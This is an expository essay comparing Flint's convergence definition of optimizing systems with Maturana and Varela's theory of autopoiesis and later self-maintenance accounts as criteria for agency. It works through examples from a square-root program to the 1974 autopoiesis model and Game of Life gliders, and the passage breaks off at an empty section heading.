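# Autopoiesis and Biological Autonomy as a Criterion for Agency

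## The question, and agency as robust convergence to a target

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. Nearly everyone counts people and dogs as agents and leaves out stones. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about many of the cases in between, such as bacteria and robots, and about what makes something an agent. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs with random tumbles between them. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so on the whole it drifts toward food. If someone moves it to another part of the dish, it drifts toward the sugar from there. Similarly, a robot might pick up a vase and carry it to a table. If someone shifts the vase while the robot is reaching for it, the vase still ends up on the table.

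On one view, the bacterium and the robot are both agents because they reach a target from many starting points and despite disturbances. By this convergence criterion, they differ only in how well they do so.

According to the rival view, the self-maintenance criterion, an agent must produce and maintain the organization that makes it act. The bacterium does this by turning sugar into its own proteins and membrane, and it would fall apart if it stopped. The robot does not benefit from moving the vase, and it depends on people to build, charge and repair it. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970s, under the name autopoiesis (self-production). Later theorists of biological autonomy added that an agent must regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to go on existing.

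The choice between the criteria matters most for machines. A computer program can easily pursue a goal past many obstacles, but it is much less clear that any program or robot maintains itself the way a cell does. The self-maintenance criterion also may not be separate from the convergence criterion, since staying alive looks at first like one more target. Judging whether it is separate requires an exact version of the convergence criterion.

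### States, basins and attractors

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. A system's state space, or configuration space, is the set of all the states it could be in. For a pendulum, this is every combination of angle and speed. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves toward from anywhere nearby and then stays in. For a pendulum with friction, hanging straight down at rest is an attractor.

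*An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014), a paper on how fluid flow becomes turbulent, defines an attractor's basin of attraction as all the initial conditions from which the system converges on that attractor in the long run. Many physical systems have several stable states, each with its own basin, and a push just over a boundary sends the system to a different state. The boundary is hard to find because the usual shortcut, which treats the system as approximately linear close to the attractor, doesn't show where a distant boundary lies, and the exact methods are impractical for all but the smallest systems. Claims that an animal has a wide basin are therefore usually based on a handful of observed recoveries.

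An open system exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings. A system left entirely alone runs down to equilibrium, where its large-scale properties stop changing. A steady flow of matter or energy can keep an open system far from equilibrium, as fuel and air do for a candle flame and food does for a cell.

### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization*, an essay for readers concerned with AI risk, Alex Flint (2020) uses these ideas to define an optimizing system. Such a system tends to evolve toward a target configuration set from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. Flint applies the definition to the robot, vase and room together, because there may be no separate part that does the optimizing.

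Many systems don't converge robustly to a target. If someone nudges one billiard ball while a set of them is still rolling, all of them may come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit. Daniel Filan, another writer on AI risk, had complained that some definitions absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps the water in a small region when the molecules could have been anywhere. Flint answers that the water begins inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside the bottle also shows no tendency to go back in.

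For systems that do qualify, Flint proposes three measurements.

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb in each. A ball rolling into a valley survives a change of position or speed. If a robot is there with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will also get past a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts it over.
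- **Duality** is the extent to which one can tell the thing doing the optimizing from the thing it works on. The robot and the vase separate cleanly.
- **Retargetability** is how far a very small change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Altering a few memory registers can send the vase to a different table, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley.

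The tree, Flint's favourite case, differs from the robot on all three counts. From a seed, a sapling or a stump, it grows toward the largest size that its soil, air and physiology allow. It can keep growing after losing its leaves or a branch, and a new trunk may sprout even if the old one is cut at the base. The robot copes with many disturbances to the vase, but a single flipped bit in a critical part of its memory can stop it. A tree also has no engine. DNA doesn't qualify, because every cell carries its own copy, and a strand does nothing without the cell's machinery to read it and the rest of the tree to collect water and light. This also makes a tree hard to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genome in all of its cells at once.

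Flint did not offer this as a definition of an agent. In the essay, a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, the robot is both, and a neural network that picks out faces in a single pass is neither. Flint comes closest to discussing agency when remarking that small changes of target, like those one can make in a robot's memory, may point toward something like it. Using convergence as a criterion for agency therefore goes beyond Flint's text, though others have done so in similar terms. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal.

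### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a computer that finds the square root of two, and it is small enough to work through completely. The program looks for the value of *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts from a guess, computes the slope of the function there, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the guess a little way downhill. With a step size of 0.05 the rule is

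new *x* = *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

The slope at 1.0 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.2. The slope at 1.2 is −2.688, so the next is 1.334. The estimate settles at 1.414 within a few more steps.

Now suppose that someone breaks in with a debugger and overwrites the current estimate. In most software, changing a working variable in the middle of a run produces a crash or a wrong answer. Here the outcome depends on the number put in:

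| Estimate written in | Next estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the original start) | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | 1.414 |
| 1.8 | 1.354, 1.399, 1.411 | 1.414 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −1.414 |
| 3.4 | −3.101, 1.622, 1.417 | 1.414 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −53,750 | nowhere |

If the estimate is overwritten with 1.8, the program still converges to the positive root. At 3, the slope is so steep that the next step crosses zero, and the program converges to the negative root instead. For positive numbers, the first edge of the basin is at the square root of 7, about 2.646. Any positive estimate below that value converges to the positive root, while an estimate of exactly that value would land on zero, where the slope is also zero, and stay there. The basin also has a separate piece beyond this edge, since from 3.4 the program overshoots twice and still returns to the positive root.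 From 4, each jump is larger than the last until the values exceed what the computer can represent.

Flint describes the starting configurations as every number the machine can represent, which is too broad for this function because an estimate of −1 goes to −1.414 however small the step. The basin's edges depend on the program's settings as well as on the problem, since a step of 0.01 would move the first edge out to about 5.2.

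The example supports a complaint, made in a later review posted under the essay, that the clause about disturbances adds nothing to the clause about the basin. Overwriting the estimate with 1.8 restarts the program from 1.8, so whether it recovers depends only on whether 1.8 lies in the basin. The complaint holds as long as the disturbance changes only variables already in the state space. The clause is still useful as a reminder to include enough variables, because a disturbance can also change the memory that stores the program, and this system has almost no robustness to such changes.

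Other readers objected to requiring a trajectory. A program could find the same minimum by algebra, setting the slope to zero and solving, with no running estimate that could be perturbed. Such a program solves an optimization problem, but it is at least awkward to fit under the definition. One reply was to treat the initial state of the whole computer as the starting point, which gives the program a trajectory but little robustness.

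### Who picks the target?

The row for 3 counts as a failure only because the target was the positive root. If we accept either square root of two, we can put both in the target configuration set, and then overwriting the estimate with 3 does no harm either. The verdict changes because we changed our description of the target, even though the computer is the same.

Several replies to Flint press this point. One returns to the satellite, which in a low orbit is not an optimizing system relative to its present orbit. It does very well relative to the target "scorched wreckage on the surface of the Earth", because thin air drags it down from nearly any low orbit. If it has thrusters that hold its orbit, it becomes an optimizing system for that orbit, with drag as the disturbance. If the target is still the wreckage, the thrusters are the disturbance. Another reply raises the general worry that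 most of the effort in calling something an optimizing system goes into finding a target set that seems like a natural class to the observer.

An observer can also inflate the basin. Suppose we add ten two-valued variables to a system's description, and the dynamics always reset them to zero. The state space becomes 1,024 times larger while the target set stays the same size, so on paper the system is a much stronger optimizer. The same problem arises without added variables. A program that only sets a variable to zero maps 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 quintillion values to one if it has 64 bits, though nobody would say the longer variable makes the task harder.

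A metal bar heated at one end also converges to an even temperature, as it does from almost any initial pattern of heat. If a spot in the middle is later warmed, the temperature evens out again. The bar is in one respect more robust than a computer, since it still conducts heat with a piece missing. If convergence is enough to make something an agent, it is hard to see why the bar would not count as one.

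Flint's essay gives part of an answer when it discusses the universe as a whole, which is also drifting toward an even spread of matter and energy. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms are already evenly spread, so the target set fills almost the entire basin and there is hardly any convergence. The same reasoning applies to an insulated bar. A reader objected that people normally count large-scale conditions, such as patterns of temperature, rather than arrangements of atoms, and that "the same everywhere" is only one of very many such conditions.

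Physics gives a firmer reason for preferring the count by atoms. Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that the microscopic laws are reversible, so two different exact states never lead to the same later state. An isolated system therefore cannot go from many possible exact states to few. Only a part of it can. The entropy that the part loses (roughly, the uncertainty about its exact state) must then leave as waste heat or build up in the memory of whatever is steering it, unless the steerer uses information it already has about the part.

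This creates a difficulty for Flint, who describes optimizing systems as physically closed. No closed system converges on anything when it is described atom by atom. Flint suggests adding an external power source or a time limit. Both help with the problem that every closed system eventually runs down, but only the power source makes the system open. The definition works best for an open system, or for a description that leaves out most of the microscopic detail. Requiring a system to export entropy excludes the insulated bar, whose entropy rises as its temperature evens out. It still admits a hot bar cooling in a cold room, which loses entropy to its surroundings, and the ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley and gives off its energy as heat.

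Daniel C also recommends a measure that depends less on the observer: algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest computer program that would print a description of the state. The result depends on the choice of programming language, though probably only slightly for realistic choices. This measure handles the padded state space fairly well. If the ten extra variables are real memory cells with arbitrary contents, clearing them is a physical change that increases entropy elsewhere, and the system deserves credit for it. If they exist only in somebody's notation, there is nothing to clear. Flint similarly insists on physical configurations, even for software. But someone still has to divide the physical states into cells before measuring anything, and an outcome can have low entropy without being anybody's goal.

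Adding retargetability as a condition would exclude the bar and the ball, since no tiny change gives either of them a new destination. But it would also rank a thermostat well above an oak tree as an agent, because a thermostat takes a new target at the turn of a dial and an oak hardly takes one at all. The reviewer who found the disturbance clause redundant wanted to require learning instead. By this definition, an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Optimization without learning covers too much, including bacteria spreading an infection and a planet warming in a runaway greenhouse. The learning requirement seems a good description of what people fear in advanced AI, but it is less obviously a description of agency, and a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient would have trouble meeting it.

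Abel and colleagues accept the relativity and generalize it. Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a system's reward function from its behaviour, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Ruling out such trivial goals requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to treat the thing as having goals. The choices of this principle, of a boundary, and of what counts as a cause and as adaptation together make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues hold that a system has agency only relative to such a frame.

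The point about goals dates back to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online summary of one of the field's founding essays, reports that the essay defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one *can interpret* as directed to a goal. Even the distinction between active and passive systems depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A plant is passive if one thinks of the sun as supplying its energy, and active if one thinks of the energy it has stored.

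Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. That is a consequence of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. They propose judging a system by its mechanism instead of its behaviour. A candidate for agency must transform its inputs by rules that change with the system's past activity, which excludes a thermostat because its rules are fixed. But description matters here too, since whether a thermostat has a memory seems to depend on how closely one looks at the switch. They list the classical on/off thermostat among systems without memory, and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also works by switching fully on or off, one class higher among systems with internal states.

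The observer objection has a limit, though, because once somebody has chosen the variables and the target set, whether the system converges is a matter of fact. An estimate of 3 goes to −1.414, and the billiard balls do not return to their old resting places, whoever is watching. The existence of many possible frames also does not make them all equally good, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among them. But the objection does weaken the idea that convergence alone can single out one target as the system's own. The satellite can be described as heading for the wreckage or, with its thrusters on, as holding its orbit, and the mathematics of basins applies equally well to both descriptions.

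### Three senses of "external"

People who favour the self-maintenance criterion often say that a machine's goals are external to it, while an organism's goals are its own. "External" can mean three different things here, and a goal can be external in one sense but not in another.

It can mean that a designer set the target, which is true of the vase-moving robot and false of the tree. Flint's definition does not require a designer. A ball in a valley satisfies it, and Flint writes of optimizing systems as things that people discover in the world, although somebody wrote the square-root program. A system with a designer can also have a target that the designer did not choose. Flint imagines a robot built to bring a ball to the bottom of a valley, in whose code a sign gets flipped. The robot then works just as hard to put the ball at the highest point, a target that nobody set if a memory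 fault flipped the sign.

A target can also be called external because an observer picked it out. In this sense, every target in Flint's scheme is external, including the tree's full height and the bacterium's sugar, because someone has to name the target configuration set before the definition applies.

Or it can mean that the target is spatially outside the system. The table is outside the robot, though inside the larger system of robot, vase and room, and the sugar is outside the bacterium. But the tree's target is a condition of the tree itself, and the square-root program's target is a condition of the computer's memory. This distinction groups the bacterium with the robot and the tree with the computer, so it doesn't separate organisms from machines.

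Many organisms are optimizing systems, and Flint's definition does not specify where a target comes from. An engineer, natural selection or the shape of a hillside may have fixed it. Optimizing systems as such therefore cannot be distinguished from organisms by saying that their goals are external and those of organisms are internal. A defender of self-maintenance needs the narrower claim that an organism's own activity determines what counts as success or failure for it, which need not be true of a system, however robustly it converges on a target.

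## Autopoiesis as Maturana and Varela defined it

In 1960, Humberto Maturana returned to Chile after six years of study and research abroad and began teaching biology to medical students at the University of Chile in Santiago. The students always asked what began when living systems began and has stayed the same in every generation since. Maturana could list features of living things, such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was.

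By 1969 Maturana thought that living systems were organized in a kind of circle, producing the components that make them up. He and Francisco Varela disliked the phrase "circular organization". In the introduction to their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana recalls finding the word "autopoiesis" while talking with a friend about Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*, or action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or production). He and Varela wrote their main essay on autopoiesis in 1972. Varela, Maturana and Uribe then presented the idea in a journal paper, *Autopoiesis* (1974), with a computer model of a minimal case.

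Maturana and Varela wanted to replace two common ways of defining life. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, calls them the components answer and the characteristics answer in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to the 1974 paper. The components answer lists the materials of living systems and their reactions, but the same molecules could float in a bag without forming a cell. The characteristics answer lists what living systems do, such as growing and replicating, and is open to Maturana's objection to the list. It also has exceptions, such as mules, which are alive but almost never reproduce.

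*Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) places the theory of autopoiesis in a tradition that resisted mainstream molecular biology and its tendency to identify life with the properties of nucleic acids. Maturana and Varela complained that the molecular biologist Jacques Monod had subordinated the individual organism to a plan belonging to its species. They put the individual first, arguing that something must exist as a unit before it can reproduce, and that things must reproduce before they can evolve, so neither reproduction nor evolution can be part of what makes something alive.

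### The definition, clause by clause

Maturana and Varela call living systems machines, meaning that no vital force is needed to explain them and that the relations between the parts matter more than what the parts are made of. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components' interactions must continuously regenerate the network that produced them. The components must also make the machine a concrete unity in the space where they exist.

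The requirement of production already excludes most machines. A running car contains a network of processes in which burning fuel pushes the pistons and the pistons turn the wheels, but none of these processes makes a piston. A factory made the parts before the car ran. In a cell, by contrast, the reactions that keep it running include those that build its proteins, nucleic acids and lipids.

The products must also feed back into the network. In Maturana and Varela's account of the cell, DNA helps specify proteins. Some of these are enzymes, which help produce more proteins, nucleic acids, lipids and small molecules called metabolites. The metabolites affect how fast the reactions go. If all these processes stopped, the relations between them would vanish, so a cell, unlike a car, has to keep working to remain the kind of thing it is.

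The clause about unity in space excludes reactions that are only autocatalytic, meaning that their products speed up their own production. If such a reaction happens in a flask, the chemicals are kept together by a flask that the reaction did not make, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, sums up the definition roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", meaning a set of chemicals that help to produce one another and also produce whatever keeps them together and apart from everything else.

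The definition does not mention energy. Maturana and Varela thought they could assume it, because components that exist and react must already have the energy to do so. Bich and Arnellos, who are sympathetic to the theory, say it left thermodynamics, among other topics, undeveloped. Later theorists had to return to thermodynamics, partly because flames and hurricanes also persist while matter and energy flow through them.

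### Organization and structure

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make the system the kind of thing it is. The structure consists of the particular parts that realize the organization at a given time, and all the actual relations between them. A cell's structure changes whenever it replaces a molecule, but its organization stays the same. If the organization changes, the system becomes a different kind of thing or falls apart.

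Maturana and Varela's use of "structure" and "organization" was not yet settled in their early papers. Bich and Arnellos point out that in a 1972 article, the two used "structure" for what they later called organization. Maturana himself concedes that the main essay doesn't separate the terms with complete rigour.

A more serious complaint, made by von Kamp (2002) in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis that McMullin supervised, is that Maturana and Varela never specify which relations make up the autopoietic organization. This leaves unclear whether all single-celled organisms share one organization or whether "autopoietic" is an adjective for many different organizations. On the first reading, a bacterium and an amoeba are the same kind of system and differ only in structure. Maturana and Varela's statements mostly support this reading, since they say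 that an autopoietic machine keeps its identity however profoundly it changes, as long as it remains autopoietic.

Maturana and Varela say that autopoietic machines are homeostatic, which means that they keep some variable constant or within limits, as a body does with its temperature. The variable that an autopoietic machine keeps constant is its own organization. Maturana and Varela present this constancy as a consequence of the definition. A network that keeps regenerating itself thereby keeps its organization, without a set point, a controller or any other additional mechanism. They even deny that "regulation" names a real process in the cell, because they think engineers carry the term over from the things they design.

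An autopoietic system also need not return to an earlier state after a disturbance. A wound may heal with different cells in a different arrangement, and the animal is still autopoietic. In terms of attractors, the animal would return to a very large set of states that all realize the same organization. Maturana and Varela did not try to write down such a set, which would probably be hard, given von Kamp's complaint.

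An allopoietic machine, such as a car factory, produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela say that its boundary depends on an observer. One person might count the loading dock and the power line as part of the factory and another might not, depending on what each regards as its inputs and outputs. A cell produces its own boundary, so that boundary does not depend on an observer. This partly answers the worry that an optimizing system's boundary and target both depend on the observer, but it does not address the target.

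Maturana and Varela also say that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. They mean that outside events, including the arrival of food, can trigger changes in a cell, but the cell's own structure determines which changes take place. An observer can still describe the cell as an allopoietic machine. A brewer, for example, can treat yeast as a device that takes in sugar and gives out alcohol, and this description is accurate, though it leaves out what makes the yeast a living thing.

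### The 1974 model

The computer model of Varela and colleagues shows how little chemistry the definition seems to need. It consists of a grid on which each position may hold a particle. There are three types of particle: substrate (S), catalyst (K) and link (L). Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the rules as chemical reactions:

| Rule | Reaction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
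| Production | K + 2S → K + L | A catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link and is itself unchanged |
| Decay | L → 2S | A link falls apart into substrate |
| Bonding | Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁ | A link joins a chain of *n* links |

A link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains rather than clumps. Neighbouring bonds must meet at an obtuse angle. In the later version that von Kamp describes, particles move by swapping places with random neighbours, while bonded links stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a chain, because a link can absorb a substrate particle on one side and release it on the other. Free links and catalysts cannot get through.

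In one run that Battle describes, the catalyst makes the first link at step 1, and the first bonds have formed by step 3. At step 8, the top link cannot bond with the link directly below it because the angle would be too sharp. The lower link has decayed by step 16, so the others can rearrange their bonds and close the chain around the catalyst.

Substrate continues to diffuse in through the closed chain, so the catalyst continues to make links. The new links are trapped inside and drift about. Eventually a link in the chain decays and leaves a gap. Because many free links are nearby, one will probably drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends. The chain thus confines the links that later repair it, and the repairs keep new links from escaping, so the boundary can persist while its parts are replaced.

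The model's catalyst doesn't fit this circle, because production depends on it but none of the rules produces it. The 1974 paper included a six-point key for recognizing an autopoietic unity, and the last point makes an exception for elements that are permanently needed to produce the others. Von Kamp argues that this exception contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition. A bacterium makes its own enzymes, so the problem lies with the model and the exception that accommodates it, and the definition doesn't need either.

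### The missing rule

In the 1990s, Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the program. He compared the published algorithm with the published results and found several significant discrepancies (McMullin 1997). McMullin and Varela reported in *Rediscovering computational autopoiesis* that unpublished source code for an early version of the model explained the discrepancies, because it contained an interaction that the 1974 paper had left out.

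McMullin and Varela named the interaction chain-based bond inhibition. It prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without this rule, as von Kamp explains, the free links inside a closed chain tend to bond with one another. Bonded links can't move, so none are available when a gap opens, and the cell falls apart after the first few decays. Once McMullin and Varela restored the rule, cells formed spontaneously and persisted in their program.

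The published description therefore lacked an essential rule for 23 years, and anyone who followed it exactly would not have obtained the repairs that made the model famous. McMullin and Varela concluded that scientists should publish their complete software. Production, decay and bonding are enough to make a closed chain, but not to make it last. Its persistence depended on the missing rule, which happened to keep spare components unbonded.

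Even with the rule restored, critics doubted that the model's cells satisfied the definition, and von Kamp concluded that they did not. When the chain has a gap, an observer sees a broken membrane, but the two loose ends do not interact, and nothing in the model makes them parts of one boundary. Nobody can predict whether the gap will close. A caption in the 1974 paper describes link production as re-establishing the unity, which suggests that the unity had lapsed. Von Kamp then built an extended model whose cells maintain their membranes differently and can divide, and judged these cells autopoietic.

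McMullin came to a similar verdict on the original model for a different reason. According to von Kamp, he pointed out that two neighbouring cells would tend to merge and lose their separate identities. His later review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis* (2004), nevertheless described the idea as very fruitful. The open problems it listed included how detailed and coarse models relate to each other and to laboratory chemistry.

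### Living systems without purposes

The second chapter of Maturana and Varela's essay is titled "Dispensability of Teleonomy". Teleonomy is the apparent purposefulness of living things, and the term is meant to avoid any suggestion of a vital force. Many biologists regarded teleonomy as an essential feature of life. Maturana and Varela deny this and conclude that living systems "are purposeless systems".

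Maturana and Varela's argument about purpose applies to machines in general. A machine's organization consists of relations between its components and rules for how they interact. These and the machine's present state determine its next state. Saying that an early state occurred for the sake of a later one adds nothing to this explanation. An observer can say it only because they have both states in mind at once, usually along with some wider context, such as the use to which people put the machine. An observer can assign a purpose in this way to any machine that follows a predictable course. Maturana and Varela treat functions similarly. When we say that a part has the function of keeping the whole going, we describe a real causal connection but add the suggestion of design ourselves.

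Maturana and Varela do not think purposes are part of what makes an organism alive. They don't object to talk of purposes as a way of communicating, because telling someone what a machine is for helps that person imagine how it works. They also allow that some organisms appear capable of setting themselves a purpose in advance, and jokingly give themselves as an example.

Maturana and Varela reject the idea that development is progress from an incomplete state to a complete one. A sapling is already fully autopoietic, so it has nothing to complete. Flint gives the example of a tree growing toward its largest possible size. Maturana and Varela would presumably accept that trees usually get taller, but would regard full height as a target that Flint had picked out.

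Maturana and Varela say that an autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organization. This doesn't require an organism to have any purpose, even that of keeping itself going, although the wording sounds like a description of a goal. Their reason is that a system whose changes failed to maintain its organization would disintegrate. Every change we observe in a surviving organism must therefore have been compatible with its survival, which is close to being true by definition.

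Battle's recent work reintroduces the idea of a goal. Battle simulated the 1974 chemistry with particles moving in continuous space, with and without the bonding rule. The average number of links was 12.46 with bonding and 17.56 without, apparently because the boundary slowed the supply of substrate to the catalyst. In a simpler numerical version with a built-in boundary, the number of links settled at about 6.6 regardless of the initial amount of substrate outside. Battle interprets this stability as an internally set goal and concludes that artificial life has a purpose, which is to survive.

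However, the figure follows from how Battle wrote the rule for the boundary. Let *L* be the number of links. Substrate enters at a rate of 1/(*L* + 1), and this formula does not contain the amount of substrate outside. Links decay at a rate of 0.01*L*, and it takes two substrate particles to replace each one. The number of links is steady when the supply matches the need:

1/(*L* + 1) = 0.02*L*.

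This simplifies to *L*(*L* + 1) = 50, so *L* is about 6.59. The initial amount of substrate cannot affect the result because it isn't in the equation. A different formula for the boundary would have given the system a different "goal". Battle has shown that the numerical model converges to a stable level, but that level seems no more the system's own than the temperature set on a thermostat is the thermostat's own.

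Maturana and Varela therefore offered autopoiesis as an account of what makes something a distinct individual that keeps existing. They did not offer it as a theory of goals, or think it needed one. The original theory describes only survival or disintegration and gives no grounds for calling either one better. Anyone who wants to use self-production as a criterion for agency therefore has to supply a further argument that such an individual can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Later theorists tried to reintroduce purpose.

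### A crystal, a cell and a glider

Maturana and Varela contrast the cell with the crystal. A crystal's kind is defined by the spatial arrangement of its components, which it can maintain simply by keeping the same atoms in the same places. The spatial arrangement inside a cell changes continuously, while the pattern of production lasts. We could learn nearly everything about a crystal from the arrangement of its molecules at one instant, but we could not learn from this whether a cell was autopoietic. A growing crystal does extend its own lattice, but only by adding molecules that something else produced, so it still does not meet the production clause.

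Maturana and Varela had cells in mind, and a cell easily meets their definition. But the definition does not mention DNA, proteins or carbon, and they expressly warn against assuming that only the chemistry of life on Earth could be autopoietic. Other kinds of system might therefore qualify, and Randall Beer has spent two decades studying an unlikely candidate.

The candidate is the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life, which is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are. In empty surroundings, a glider is a group of five squares that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The squares stay in place, and the pattern travels because they turn on ahead of it and off behind it.

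Beer began to examine the glider in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats each application of the rule to a square and its neighbours as a process, which can turn the central square on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off. The results of these processes help to trigger the next ones, so one can draw a network of which processes depend on which. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the full network, which has to allow for different surroundings and contains 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. The network is closed, meaning that its processes keep producing the conditions for one another, except for 32 that contribute nothing further and amount to waste. Beer and colleagues also showed that one can recover the glider's shape from the dependencies alone, apart from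 rotations and reflections.

The glider is small enough that they could also calculate exactly which surroundings it survives. They considered a region of 78 squares, made up of the glider and two layers of surroundings. There are about 144 quadrillion ways to fill in this region with a glider at the centre, and in about 183 trillion of them, or about one in 786, there is still a glider at the next step. The count gives equal weight to every arrangement, including the crowded ones, so it doesn't predict how long a glider will last in practice. On an otherwise empty grid, it lasts forever. But the glider is evidently fragile, so a closed network of production does not make a system robust.

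Beer had already sorted disturbances into destructive and nondestructive ones in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, and Gaul's *Biological Organisation and Viability* (2025) extends the approach to wider classes of automata. Whether the glider is autopoietic remains debatable, because it only switches squares on or off and the squares exist without it. Maturana and Varela define components by their role in the network, in whatever space they exist, which leaves some room for calling the glider autopoietic. They reserve the word "living" for autopoiesis in physical space, so a glider could be autopoietic without being alive. Bich and Arnellos interpret the theory more strictly. They argue that autopoiesis can occur only in a domain whose parts transform one another as molecules do, and it is doubtful that squares switching on and off are enough like molecules.

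### Does it need a boundary, and can it come in degrees?

Another reason Battle gives for excluding the glider is that it has no clear structural boundary. Maturana and Varela's texts do not settle whether this disqualifies it. Von Kamp noticed that the word "boundary" is absent from their definition, which requires only a concrete unity in space, whereas the six-point key of 1974 requires an identifiable boundary whose components the system has produced. The glider fails if a boundary has to be something like a membrane, but it may pass if the network itself only has to determine what belongs to it, because the dependencies determine which squares are involved at each step.

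McMullin's version of the requirement is more useful than either, because it describes what a boundary has to do. The network should produce whatever confines it, and this confinement should be able to keep two identically organized networks apart. Two bacteria can lie side by side without merging, but the cells in the 1974 model would tend to merge. Gliders also tend to fail this test, since two that collide usually destroy each other or turn into something else. The test does not strictly require a wall, but it is hard to think of anything else that keeps networks apart as well.

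Without the spatial requirement, many more systems would count as autopoietic. In a preface to Maturana and Varela's essay, the management theorist Stafford Beer argued that firms, universities and whole countries are autopoietic, and therefore alive. Maturana and Varela had not agreed on the social implications of their theory. In a 1979 book, Varela introduced a broader class of systems, whose processes depend on one another and mark the system off as a unit. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, explains that these systems are "autonomous" in Varela's sense, but that only those that also produce their own components are autopoietic. A firm might well be autonomous in this sense, but it is not autopoietic because it does not produce its employees.

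Maturana and Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not, with no intermediate cases. They argued that autopoietic organization defines the system as a unit, so no such unit exists until that organization is in place. An observer may describe a collection of molecules as nearly autopoietic, but this is a comparison in the observer's mind. On this view, the first living system cannot have arisen gradually, even if its ingredients accumulated over a long time.

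The Game of Life supports this, since any arrangement of squares either contains a glider or does not, and a glider can appear in a single step from an arrangement that had none. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* explains how the number of gliders changes from random starting grids by treating creation, persistence and destruction as separate events. But the distinction is sharp because every square on the grid is fully on or fully off and time passes in whole steps.

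Even the 1974 model has a borderline case, when the chain has a gap that a free link is about to fill. On a strict reading, the autopoietic system has ceased to exist, and a new one will come into being a moment later with the same catalyst and almost all the same links. It seems more natural to say that one system was briefly damaged, but then we would have to decide how wide a gap can be and how long it can last, and the definition specifies neither. The argument against intermediate systems shows that "autopoietic" has a strict definition, but it doesn't show that real chemical systems divide sharply into those that are autopoietic and those that aren't.

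If autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, as the strict view holds, a dog and a bacterium are equally autopoietic, and whatever makes the dog more of an agent must be something the original definition leaves out. The convergence criterion, by contrast, can rank the dog above the bacterium, because robustness and retargetability both come in degrees.

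## How later theorists define self-maintenance

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, argue that the theory of autopoiesis does not properly explain how a cell's self-maintenance differs from the water cycle. Seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Each stage supplies the next, yet nobody thinks the cycle maintains itself as a cell does. According to the theory, a living system is open to matter and energy but closed in its organization. The theory leaves unclear how the openness and the closure are connected, and which parts of a cell form the closed organization.

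Part of the problem is that Maturana and Varela took thermodynamics for granted. Unlike a candle flame, a cell has structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct the flow of matter and energy and remain afterwards. But Maturana and Varela classed both an enzyme and the small molecules it acts on as components. Later theorists tried to separate what flows through a living system from what directs the flow.

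### Varela's closed networks

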